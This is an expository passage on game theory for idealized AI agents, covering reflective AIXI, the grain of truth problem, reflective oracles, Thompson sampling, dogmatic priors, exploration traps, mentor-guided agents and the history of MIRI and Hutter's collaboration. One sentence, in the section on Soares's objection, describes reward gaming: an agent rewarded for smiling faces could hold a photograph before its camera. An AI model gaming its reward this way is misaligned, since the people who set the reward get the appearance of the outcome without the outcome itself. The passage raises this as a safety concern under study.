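This positive weight gives reflective AIXI a convergence guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\pi$ any policy. For an agent that follows $\pi$ in $\mu$, Leike and colleagues show that

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\bar\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0$$

with probability 1. The first term is the true value of continuing with $\pi$, and the second is the value that the mixture predicts. This is *on-policy value convergence*, which means that the agent learns what its own policy will earn in the situations it actually reaches. Dominance is again the reason, and the result holds whether or not the environment contains other agents.

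The theorem does not cover actions that the agent never takes. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 1, but reflective AIXI starts out nearly certain that pressing the second would end all rewards forever. It may then press only the first button, correctly predicting a reward of 0.5 each time and never getting any evidence about the second.

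## The grain of truth problem and its solution for known games

The agent with two buttons stayed ignorant because it didn't know how its world worked. In a game with known rules, a player can calculate the payoff of every combination of actions and only has to learn what the other players will do. In the early 1990s, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which players who learn this way end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

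### Learning to play an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's actions after every round. Players discount future rewards by a factor of γ, so each round counts γ times as much as the one before.

A player starts with beliefs about each opponent's strategy for the whole infinite game, and the beliefs about different opponents are independent. The player updates these beliefs by Bayes's rule and plays a best response to them. The player doesn't have to know the opponents' payoffs or assume that the opponents are rational.

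The theorem requires these beliefs to be compatible with the truth. Kalai and Lehrer (1990) express this as a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. A weaker condition, *absolute continuity*, is enough. It requires that any event with positive probability in the game also have positive probability in each player's beliefs.

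An *ε-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. By the theorem, for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a time after which the players play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. "Almost" means that some set of possible futures has probability above 1 − ε both in the actual game and in the equilibrium, and within this set the two probabilities of any event differ by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

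The proof first shows that the players learn to predict the game, for much the same reason that Solomonoff induction learns to predict a string. Their beliefs become nearly correct, so a best response to those beliefs is nearly a best response to the opponents' actual strategies.

A player's beliefs may stay wrong about situations that never arise. For example, Alice may cooperate with Bob only because she wrongly believes that he would punish her forever if she didn't. She never tests this belief, so Bayes's rule never corrects it. Kalai and Lehrer address this by comparing the players' actual strategies with a different set, in which Bob really would respond to a deviation as Alice expects. These strategies produce nearly the same play, and Alice has no reason to deviate from them. The players' actual strategies may therefore not be an ε-Nash equilibrium, even though their play looks like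 one. The argument relies on Alice knowing the game, which ensures that Bob could actually do whatever she fears.

### The problem

The theorem doesn't show how the players could come to have such beliefs. Alice and Bob each play a best response to their beliefs about the other, and each must give positive probability to the strategy the other actually plays. Leike states the grain of truth problem as Hutter's 2009 question of how to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayesian agents whose priors give positive weight to every policy in the class.

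A class that is too small to be interesting is easy to find. If each player is certain that the others will follow a given Nash equilibrium, whichever one it is, then everyone is right from the start and has nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large. It is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

Wyeth and colleagues define two versions of the property that a solution needs. Both require that the class contain an optimal policy for each player's beliefs, and both must hold whichever policies in the class the other players choose. They differ in what they require of the beliefs:

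- The *weak* grain of truth property requires absolute continuity.
- The *strong* property requires the beliefs to be a weighted mixture that gives positive weight to the player's true subjective environment, which is the game together with all the other players.

For example, suppose Bob will first defect in round $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, while Alice believes that this probability is $3 \cdot 4^{-n}$. Alice gives positive probability to every round in which Bob might first defect, so absolute continuity holds. But she underestimates the probability of a first defection in round 10 by a factor of about 340, and the factor grows without limit in later rounds. If she gave Bob's true strategy a positive weight $w$, she could never underestimate the probability of any event by a factor of more than $1/w$. Her beliefs therefore have the weak property but give no positive weight to Bob's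 strategy. The weak property is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but the results for unknown games need a version of the strong one.

### A small class for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Leike uses these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Alice defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

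Defecting always gives a payoff 1/4 higher than cooperating in a single round, but in a repeated game it may be worth cooperating so that the other player continues to cooperate.

Let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates until round $t$ begins or either player has defected, and then defects forever. So $g_1$ always defects, and $g_\infty$ never defects first. The class consists of $g_1, g_2, g_3, \dots$ and $g_\infty$.

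This class contains a best response to any beliefs over the class. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob uses one of these strategies but doesn't know which. Once either player has defected, she knows that Bob will defect forever. She then gets 1/4 per round by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so she defects forever too. Before the first defection, both players have cooperated in every round, so there is only one possible history of each length. Alice only has to choose the round, if any, in which she will be the first to defect. If she chooses round $t$, her strategy is $g_t$, and if she chooses never to defect first, it is $g_\infty$.

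Her choice depends on her prior. If γ is above 1/3 and she is nearly certain that Bob uses $g_{10}$, her best response is $g_9$, which defects one round before he does. Suppose instead that γ is 0.9 and Bob uses either $g_\infty$ or $g_1$. Cooperating in the first round raises her total discounted reward by 4.25 if he uses $g_\infty$ and lowers it by 0.25 if he uses $g_1$. She should therefore cooperate if she assigns $g_\infty$ a probability above 1/18.

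If both players give positive weight to every strategy in the class and play best responses from it, each has a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. For example, if Alice's best response under her prior is $g_9$ and Bob's under his is $g_\infty$, they cooperate for eight rounds, Alice defects in the ninth, and both defect from the tenth on.

Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the class destroys this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Alice gives probability 0.9 to $g_1$, almost 0.1 to tit-for-tat, and a tiny amount to each of the other strategies. Since Bob will probably defect in the first round, she should defect too. If he cooperates, he is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat. He will then copy her defection in round 2, but if she cooperates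 from round 2 on, he will cooperate from round 3 on. She gets nothing in round 2 and 3/4 per round afterwards, which is much better than the 1/4 per round she would get by always defecting.

Alice's best response is therefore to defect once and then cooperate if Bob cooperated. Neither the $g_t$ nor tit-for-tat does this, because the $g_t$ never cooperate after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first. One could add Alice's new strategy to the class, but Bob would then have to consider it, and his best response might be missing too.

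Leike notes that only toy examples like this one were known before reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues say it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class.

### Policies that share an oracle

The solution is the class of all policies that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can follow. The oracle completes any machine that might not halt, so every machine on the list defines a policy. The class contains every computable policy, including all the $g_t$, tit-for-tat and Alice's strategy of making peace.

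We already know that a machine with the oracle can follow an optimal policy in any environment that such machines can produce. We still need to show that a player's beliefs about the opponents define such an environment.

Alice doesn't know which policy Bob uses, but by a theorem of Harold Kuhn, she can treat her uncertainty as a single random policy. Suppose she thinks that Bob always plays heads with probability 0.6, and flips a fair coin every round with probability 0.4. She expects heads in the first round with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If heads comes up, the probability that he always plays heads rises to 0.75, and she expects heads again with probability 0.875. A policy that randomizes with these probabilities would look the same to her as Bob does. Her beliefs about Bob are therefore a *mixture policy*, which Wyeth and colleagues call ζ. They prove that ζ can itself belong to the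 class.

If the prior weights add up to 1, a machine with the oracle can calculate the mixture's probabilities to any accuracy, so the mixture is in the class. For simplicity weights, which add up to less than 1, Wyeth and colleagues use the self-referential program $Q$ from the previous section, with policies and actions in place of environments and percepts. By the same argument as before, the completion of $Q$, called ζ, dominates every policy in the class and is itself in the class.

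The completion can make ζ differ from an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Suppose the only two policies are always cooperating, with weight 0.5, and always defecting, with weight 0.3. In the first round, $Q$ cooperates with probability 0.5, defects with probability 0.3, and otherwise outputs no action. The oracle might assign the missing 0.2 to defection, so that ζ gives each action a probability of 0.5. After a defection, $Q$ divides by this completed probability, so it defects again with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the oracle might assign the missing 0.4 to cooperation. A player with these beliefs would give a 40% chance to cooperation after a defection, which neither policy ever does.

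This can't continue for long, because after two defections $Q$ defects with probability 0.3/(0.5 × 0.6) = 1, which leaves no missing probability to assign. The missing 0.2 has acted like the weight of a third policy that defects first and then cooperates. In general, if we subtract the weighted sum of the policies from ζ, the remainder is never negative and adds up like a probability, with a total equal to the missing weight. So ζ is a Bayesian mixture with one extra policy, which depends on the oracle. This policy may lie outside the class, but the convergence proof still holds because it uses only dominance.

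### The convergence result

We consider a repeated game with computable payoffs in which every player uses ζ as their beliefs about each opponent.

1. The game is computable and ζ is in the class, so a machine with the oracle can produce the environment that each player expects.
2. A machine with the oracle can follow an optimal policy in that environment, so each player has a best response in the class.
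3. Because ζ dominates the class, it gives every course of action at least a fixed fraction of the probability that an opponent's actual policy gives it.
4. With several opponents, these fractions multiply. If there are two opponents and each fraction is $2^{-50}$, a player gives every history at least $2^{-100}$ times its true probability. This is enough for absolute continuity.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so for every ε > 0 the players eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

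This argument isn't circular, because ζ is defined before anyone chooses a best response, and the environment a player expects doesn't depend on that player's own policy. The players can have different priors, since any positive weights that a program can approximate from below give a mixture that belongs to the class and dominates it. But they must use the same oracle, and if that oracle is limit-computable, so are their policies.

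In matching pennies, the result implies that both players eventually choose heads about half the time. Suppose the matcher's probability of heads differs from one half by δ in the current round. The mismatcher could exploit this once and then flip a fair coin forever. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the current round has a weight of 1 − γ, so this gives the mismatcher $(1-\gamma)\delta$ more than one half. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can get more than one half plus ε, and neither can gain more than ε by deviating. It follows that

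$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the matcher plays heads between 48% and 52% of the time.

As in the previous section, the players can randomize because they use the oracle to compare actions, and its answer may be random when actions tie.

### The 2016 solution and the 2025 correction

Leike and colleagues called their 2016 paper a formal solution to the grain of truth problem because reflective AIXI gives positive weight to environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. They also considered players who know one another's policies from the start. The proof for this case, in Leike's thesis, uses $n$ programs that each contain a description of all $n$. Each program works out the environment the others create for it and follows an optimal policy there. As in one-shot games, the programs halt because they query the oracle about one another instead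 of running one another. Their policies form a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning they are best responses after every possible history, including those that never occur. In repeated matching pennies, both players flip a fair coin in every round.

Kalai and Lehrer's players, however, have to learn one another's strategies. For this case, the 2016 paper says only that their theorem "immediately implies" convergence. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier work did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper focused on unknown games, where its main result was about a different kind of agent that uses Thompson sampling.

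Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply directly to the 2016 mixture, which ranges over whole environments, each combining a game with all the opponents. Their players know the game and have separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy. Applying the theorem requires a class of policies that contains a mixture over its own members, and a proof that the class also contains best responses to that mixture. The 2025 paper explicitly constructs such a class, which the 2016 paper did not, and proves the convergence result above.

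It also corrects the 2016 paper's claim that every player must know the others are Bayesian. A player only has to give positive weight to the policies the others actually follow, however those policies were chosen. The 2016 paper also assumed that all players have the same two actions, while the new proof allows each player its own finite set of actions.

The correction does not change the 2016 paper's conclusion that Bayesian players with a shared reflective oracle converge in known repeated games, and there is now a proof of it.

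### Nachbar's theorem

Several theorems had suggested that a large class with a grain of truth might be impossible. John Nachbar proved the best known of them in 1997 and extended it in 2005. It covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as every other and choosing first is a disadvantage. Matching pennies is an example, because a player who shows their coin first always loses.

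Wyeth and colleagues list four properties that no class of policies can have together in such a game:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** there is a fixed ε > 0 such that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random one gives a probability above ε.
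- **Consistency:** each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher has a deterministic best response. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for the mismatcher that makes the same calculation and plays the opposite side, so the matcher loses every round. But by learnability, the matcher learns to predict this opponent and could then win nearly every round, so its policy was not a best response. The same argument rules out random policies. If a random policy is a best response, then so is a deterministic policy that only takes actions the random one might take, and by purity, the class contains such a policy.

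The oracle class has the other three properties but lacks purity, as a policy given by Leike shows. The policy uses a list of all the machines that can query the oracle. In round $t$, it queries the oracle on whether the $t$-th machine plays heads with probability above one half, given the history so far. It then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no.

Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere on the list. If a policy is the 50th machine, then in round 50 it takes an action to which Leike's policy gives probability zero. So every deterministic policy in the class takes at least one action that Leike's policy rules out, and purity fails for every ε.

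Leike's policy is also on the list. When it reaches its own number, it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite, as the liar machine does, so it has to flip a fair coin. Without the flip, it would be deterministic and satisfy purity trivially.

The same randomness protects the matcher from an opponent that tries to do the opposite, because the opponent can learn only the matcher's odds.

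### Random payoffs and exact indifference

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. Each payoff in these games includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution.

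Suppose that the matcher wins $1+x$ for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, where $x$ is the random amount. If the matcher cares only about the current round, it is indifferent between the two sides only when it expects heads with probability exactly $1/(2+x)$. For any forecast, this holds for at most one value of $x$. There are only countably many histories, and therefore only countably many forecasts, so with probability 1 the matcher is never indifferent.

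A rational player who is never indifferent never randomizes. If both players are deterministic and each learns to predict the other, one of them is losing rounds it knows how to win. So the players either fail to predict each other or are not rational.

Leike and Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't contradict the convergence result. The first is that the convergence result covers only payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many of these, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability 0. The working paper by Kalai and Lehrer already contained a positive result for players who are uncertain about one another's payoffs. The contrast arises because a prior can give positive weight to each of countably many payoffs, but not to every point in an interval.

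The second reason is that the oracle can make players exactly indifferent. Suppose both players in ordinary matching pennies care only about the current round, and each now gives the other's true policy a weight of 0.3. The matcher's other hypotheses give an average probability of 0.55 that the mismatcher plays heads, and the mismatcher's give 0.5 that the matcher does. If the matcher were certain to play heads, the mismatcher would expect heads with probability 0.65 and play tails. The matcher's forecast for heads would then be 0.385, so it would play tails, a contradiction. Assuming the matcher is certain to play tails leads to a similar contradiction.

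So the matcher must be indifferent, which means that its forecast is exactly 0.5. The mismatcher therefore plays heads with a probability $h$ that satisfies

$$0.3h + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.5$$

This gives $h \approx 0.38$. By the same reasoning, the matcher plays heads with probability 0.5. As the players become more certain of each other's policies, $h$ approaches 0.5 as well. The oracle can also affect the forecasts by how it completes machines that never halt, since these are among the players' hypotheses.

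One could object that this is too convenient. Foster and Young treat exact indifference as a coincidence that never happens, and the oracle seems to adjust the players' beliefs until it does. The objection is partly right, because the mismatcher expects the same reward from either side and so has no reason of its own to choose heads 38% of the time. It does so only because no other odds are consistent with the definition of a reflective oracle. The same is true of any equilibrium in random strategies. Still, one might have hoped that learning would explain how players arrive at such odds, and here the oracle is part of the explanation.

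It also matters whether the oracle is chosen before or after the payoffs are drawn. Foster and Young's argument works only if beliefs stay fixed while the payoffs vary. Every number is computable with some reflective oracle, so once the payoffs are known, one could choose an oracle that makes them computable. But if the oracle is fixed first, payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution will almost certainly be ones that no machine with that oracle can compute, so the theorem applies.

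However, the players can avoid this problem with almost no loss if each rounds their own payoffs to, say, nine decimal places and plays a best response for the rounded values. The rounded values fit into a program, so the player's policy is in the class, and the opponents give it positive weight without knowing the payoffs. The convergence result then holds for the rounded game, and any ε-Nash equilibrium of that game is an (ε + 10⁻⁹)-Nash equilibrium of the real one. So for players who share an oracle, Foster and Young's theorem is an obstacle only if they optimize for their exact payoffs.

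The players of the rounded game still have to randomize, so rounding doesn't remove the need for exact indifference. Even with the oracle, the players still have to learn whom they are facing. If the matcher gave the mismatcher's true policy a weight of only 0.05, and the matcher's other hypotheses favoured heads by 0.8 to 0.2, no choice of odds could bring its forecast of heads down to 0.5. The matcher would play heads with certainty, and could lose repeatedly until it had learned more about its opponent.

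## Learning when the game itself is unknown

Suppose a player doesn't know the rules of the game, the payoffs, or even that other players exist. It sees only its own actions and percepts, and its hypotheses are all the environments that machines with the shared oracle can produce. Wyeth and colleagues show that these hypotheses include the player's true subjective environment if the game and the other players' policies are computable with the oracle. The player therefore has a grain of truth, and it learns to predict the payoff its own policy will bring.

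This is not enough for an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game, so they fear only what their opponents could actually do. A player who doesn't know the game can fear outcomes that are impossible in it, and may never test those fears.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. They start with an ordinary mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

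$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is a *dogmatic prior*. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so Bayes's rule never changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.1, the agent always believes with probability 10/11 that deviating would end all rewards. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11, so the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 from doing so.

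More data cannot correct this belief, because all the data come from following $\pi$. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it forecast. Reflective AIXI has the problem because a machine with the oracle can copy the mixture's forecasts and so produce $\nu$.

Leike and colleagues apply this to repeated matching pennies. One dogmatic prior makes the matcher repeat the cycle heads, heads, tails, and another makes the mismatcher always play heads. The matcher wins two rounds out of three, so the average reward is 2/3 for the matcher and 1/3 for the mismatcher. Each player learns to expect about its own average. If ε is small enough, these expectations never fall below ε, and neither player deviates.

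This is not an equilibrium. The mismatcher could earn 1/2 on average by flipping a fair coin, whatever the matcher did. The matcher could win every round by playing heads for as long as the mismatcher does.

These priors are contrived, but a Bayesian agent with ordinary beliefs can also stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 it gives 0 forever. The probability that it starts giving 1 at step $i$ is $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, and γ is 0.9.

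At step 0, pressing the second button once and then returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay is now 1/103. Another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent never presses the second button again, even if it starts paying at step 200.

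### Asymptotic optimality and Thompson sampling

A policy $\pi$ is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0$$

on the histories that $\pi$ produces. The first term is the most that any policy could earn from this point on, and the second is what $\pi$ will earn. If the expected value of the difference goes to zero, the policy is asymptotically optimal *in mean*. If the difference itself goes to zero with probability 1, the policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal. The Bayesian agents above are neither.

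Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that a different use of the same beliefs achieves optimality in mean. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, works as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probability equal to its current posterior weight.
2. Follow an optimal policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*.
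3. Update the weights on everything observed so far, and return to step 1.

The effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the future's total discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of γ, this is the smallest $k$ with $\gamma^k \le \varepsilon$. For γ = 0.9, it is 22 steps when ε is 0.1 and 44 steps when ε is 0.01. The algorithm shrinks ε toward zero, so it follows each draw for longer and longer. This gives plans whose rewards come only after many steps enough time to produce them.

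With the two buttons, a Thompson sampler keeps exploring. After a failed press at step 100, the probability of drawing a hypothesis in which the second button already works rises toward 1/103 as time passes. The agent is therefore certain to press it again eventually, and if the button works by then, the agent finds out. If the button still doesn't work, the agent tries it less and less often, because the probability rises to a lower limit after each failure. After a failed press at step 1,000, for example, that limit is 1/1,003.

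A dogmatic prior also stops constraining the agent's actions. The true environment may start with a weight of one in a million, but its weight does not go to zero, so the agent eventually draws it and deviates. The rewards continue, which refutes $\nu$ at once.

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups. Those in the first group have optimal policies that are also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Those in the second predict more reward than the true environment can give, and they lose weight when the agent follows their policies and receives less than predicted. Those in the third predict too little reward, and they lose weight when the agent draws an environment from the first group and receives more than they predict.

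Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe an environment in which testing a false hypothesis takes two steps. After the first step, the agent would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the hypothesis it sampled and takes the second. For γ = 0.9, its policy at that moment is worth at least 0.045 less than the optimal policy. This happens infinitely often, though with a probability that shrinks toward zero.

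### Convergence in unknown games

Leike and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem about games. It applies to any game that a machine with the oracle can produce, including games without repeated rounds. If every player follows a policy that is computable with the oracle and asymptotically optimal in mean, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1.

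The proof is short. Each player's subjective environment belongs to the class, so the player's expected shortfall from a best response goes to zero. A shortfall is never negative, so it can't often be large if its average is small. For example, once each player's expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability that a given player has a shortfall above 0.05 is at most 2%. With two players, the probability that at least one does is at most 4%, so their policies form a 0.05-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 96%.

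Thompson sampling meets the theorem's conditions if a machine with the oracle can carry it out. With a limit-computable oracle, this gives a single set of limit-computable policies that converge in this sense in every computable game.

Wyeth and colleagues state explicitly that the prior's weights must add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle must be able to compute them to any requested accuracy. The usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1, so with them some draws would produce no environment and the algorithm would get stuck.

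For a Bayesian agent, the oracle can make up for the missing weight by completing the mixture, as it did in known games, so the 2016 paper treated the gap as unimportant. But Thompson sampling needs the individual weights to draw from, which the completed mixture doesn't supply. Completing each weight separately may give numbers that don't add up to 1. Dividing every weight by the total doesn't work either, because a machine can approximate the total only from below.

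The condition is easy to meet with a different prior. For example, one can give the $n$th machine on the list a weight of $2^{-n}$. These weights add up to 1, and every environment in the class still gets a positive weight.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a stronger form of convergence for agents that predict their own future rewards directly and take a random action at a small constant rate. Given a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can provide, several such agents reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1 and stay there. The 2016 theorem shows only that departures from equilibrium become improbable. However, Kim and Lee's agents have to fix ε in advance, and they never stop exploring. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, Kim and Lee's theorem allows at most one exploratory step in 2,000 on average.

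### Why the equilibrium is not subgame perfect

Players who know the game and one another's policies can play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Leike and colleagues point out that learners in an unknown game generally fail to do this, because they cannot learn about parts of the game they never reach.

Suppose Alice's first move determines whether she and Bob play matching pennies forever or some other game forever. If she chooses matching pennies, they never see the other game, and their policies for it may be terrible. The theorem still holds because it covers only the histories that occur. It holds even if both would have earned far more in the other game, because it compares each policy only with what is still possible after Alice's move.

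### Exploration and traps

The same feature of the definition makes exploration dangerous. Suppose matching pennies has a third action that ends the game and gives both players a reward of 0 forever. Players who know the rules would avoid it. But a Thompson sampler gives some weight to a hypothesis that matches the true environment except that the third action gives a reward of 1 forever. No evidence counts against this hypothesis until someone takes the action, so eventually one of the players samples the hypothesis and takes it. From then on every policy earns 0, so the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium.

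Leike, Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a high reward. Once caught, the agent counts as optimal because no action available to it would do better.

Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this observation, assuming that the agent's prospects never approach those of receiving maximum reward forever. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tried some course of action only ten times, though the opportunity kept recurring. Some computable environment matches the true one except that the eleventh try leads to maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes that try, its experience would be the same in both environments. It would keep missing the better option in the second, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The agent must therefore try every course of action again and again if the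 opportunity keeps recurring.

If one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. So with probability 1, the agent is either eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

They prove a similar theorem for *weakly* asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time, and they count Thompson sampling among these. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. The third action in matching pennies shows the danger but doesn't settle that question, because the tempting hypothesis keeps its weight until an agent tests it.

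Fear of the unknown therefore hurts players in ordinary matching pennies but would save them in the version with a trap, and they can't tell in advance which version they are in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, no learner can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

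One option is to assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes, which rules out traps. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that under this assumption, and with a suitable discount function, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses by not following the best informed policy from the start goes to zero.

Another approach is to leave exploration to someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues define an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. It defers less and less often over time, and in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They tested it in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than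 Thompson sampling and two other exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, so it could still enter a trap while acting on its own beliefs.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this remaining risk with an agent that plans for bad possibilities. With high probability, the agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, and it still does at least as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee about reward, which includes losses from early mistakes. Their learner's average loss per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. But they assume that the learner can observe the state of its world and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar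 ones. These assumptions may not hold in the general environments of this section.

These guarantees compare a single learner with its mentor, so they do not replace the convergence theorem. If every player in a game only matched its mentor, play might not approach an equilibrium, because the mentors' policies might not be best responses to one another.

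## The joint work of MIRI researchers and Hutter's group

The convergence theorem for unknown games combines ideas from two groups with different aims. The reflective oracle came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. AIXI and the analysis of Thompson sampling came from Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University in Canberra, and his collaborators.

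### Hutter's list of open problems

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter described open questions in the theory of AIXI. He believed AIXI had solved the conceptual problems of artificial intelligence and left only computational ones. He compared it to minimax, the strategy that secures the best result a player can guarantee in games like chess. Nobody can compute this strategy for most interesting games, but most game-playing programs approximate it.

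Hutter had already analysed AIXI against a perfect minimax player. Two AIXIs playing each other are harder to analyse, because neither is a computable environment for the other. He suspected that for most classes of environments, perhaps all, a Bayesian agent that uses the class creates an environment outside it. He asked whether any interesting class avoids this, whether two AIXIs would learn to play minimax strategies, and whether AIXIs do well among other agents in general.

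He ranked 28 open problems by importance, difficulty and time required. The grain of truth problem came first in importance, third in difficulty and fourth in time. He wrote that a satisfactory solution should be "worth a Nobel prize or Turing award".

*Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, a forum post, responds to this list with an alternative to reflective oracles. It proposes agents whose hypotheses are incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of constraints on the environment, and the agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible result. Such an agent can have a true hypothesis about an opponent without fully modeling the opponent.

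### Soares's objection to Hutter's setting

MIRI's researchers started from a disagreement with Hutter about which problem AIXI solves. In January 2015 Soares wrote that if Hutter's setting described the real world, the problem of general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI. He argued that the setting doesn't describe the real world, because a real agent is part of the universe that computes it. Solomonoff induction can learn any computable environment only because the predictor is larger than all of them, and an agent can't be larger than the world it is in.

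Soares called the realistic version of the task *naturalized induction* and listed three questions that one would have to answer just to state it properly:

- Which environments contain a given agent? Most Turing machines don't run its algorithm anywhere, and nobody has a good definition of what it means for one to do so.
- How should one score the agent's predictions, if it can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict?
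- How much weight should each possible world get? Simpler worlds should get more, but it is not obvious how to measure the simplicity of a "possible reality".

Soares also objected to rewards. An agent that is rewarded whenever its camera shows smiling faces can get the reward by putting a photograph in front of the lens. To make an agent produce diamonds, people have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, which may describe physics in unfamiliar terms. Soares thought these problems mattered for safety because testing alone could not show that a system more intelligent than people was reliable.

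Reflective oracles do not answer any of the three questions, but MIRI saw them as progress. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016), then MIRI's chief operating officer, called them a step in the right direction for naturalized induction because they need no privileged distinction between agent and environment. In the one-shot games, for example, an agent is just a subroutine of the world program.

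### How the collaboration arose

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, and work on them began before 2015. Fallenstein was at MIRI, and Taylor joined its staff in August 2015. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops*. Fallenstein and colleagues presented a short version of their paper at a logic conference in Taipei in October 2015.

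The other 2015 paper, by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, applies the oracles to AIXI. It cites both Hutter's list of open problems and Soares's report, so the MIRI researchers knew of Hutter's list before the joint paper.

Jan Leike, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, linked the two groups. He and Fallenstein attended a MIRI workshop in Oxford in November 2013, when Leike was at the University of Freiburg. Participants worked on reflective agents and on probabilities for logical statements. Leike and Fallenstein also attended a workshop on decision theory in Berkeley in June 2015, by which time Leike had moved to Canberra. In his thesis, Leike thanks MIRI for supporting his travel and for enabling him to run MIRIx workshops, research meetings that MIRI sponsors and other people organize. These records do not show who suggested the joint paper.

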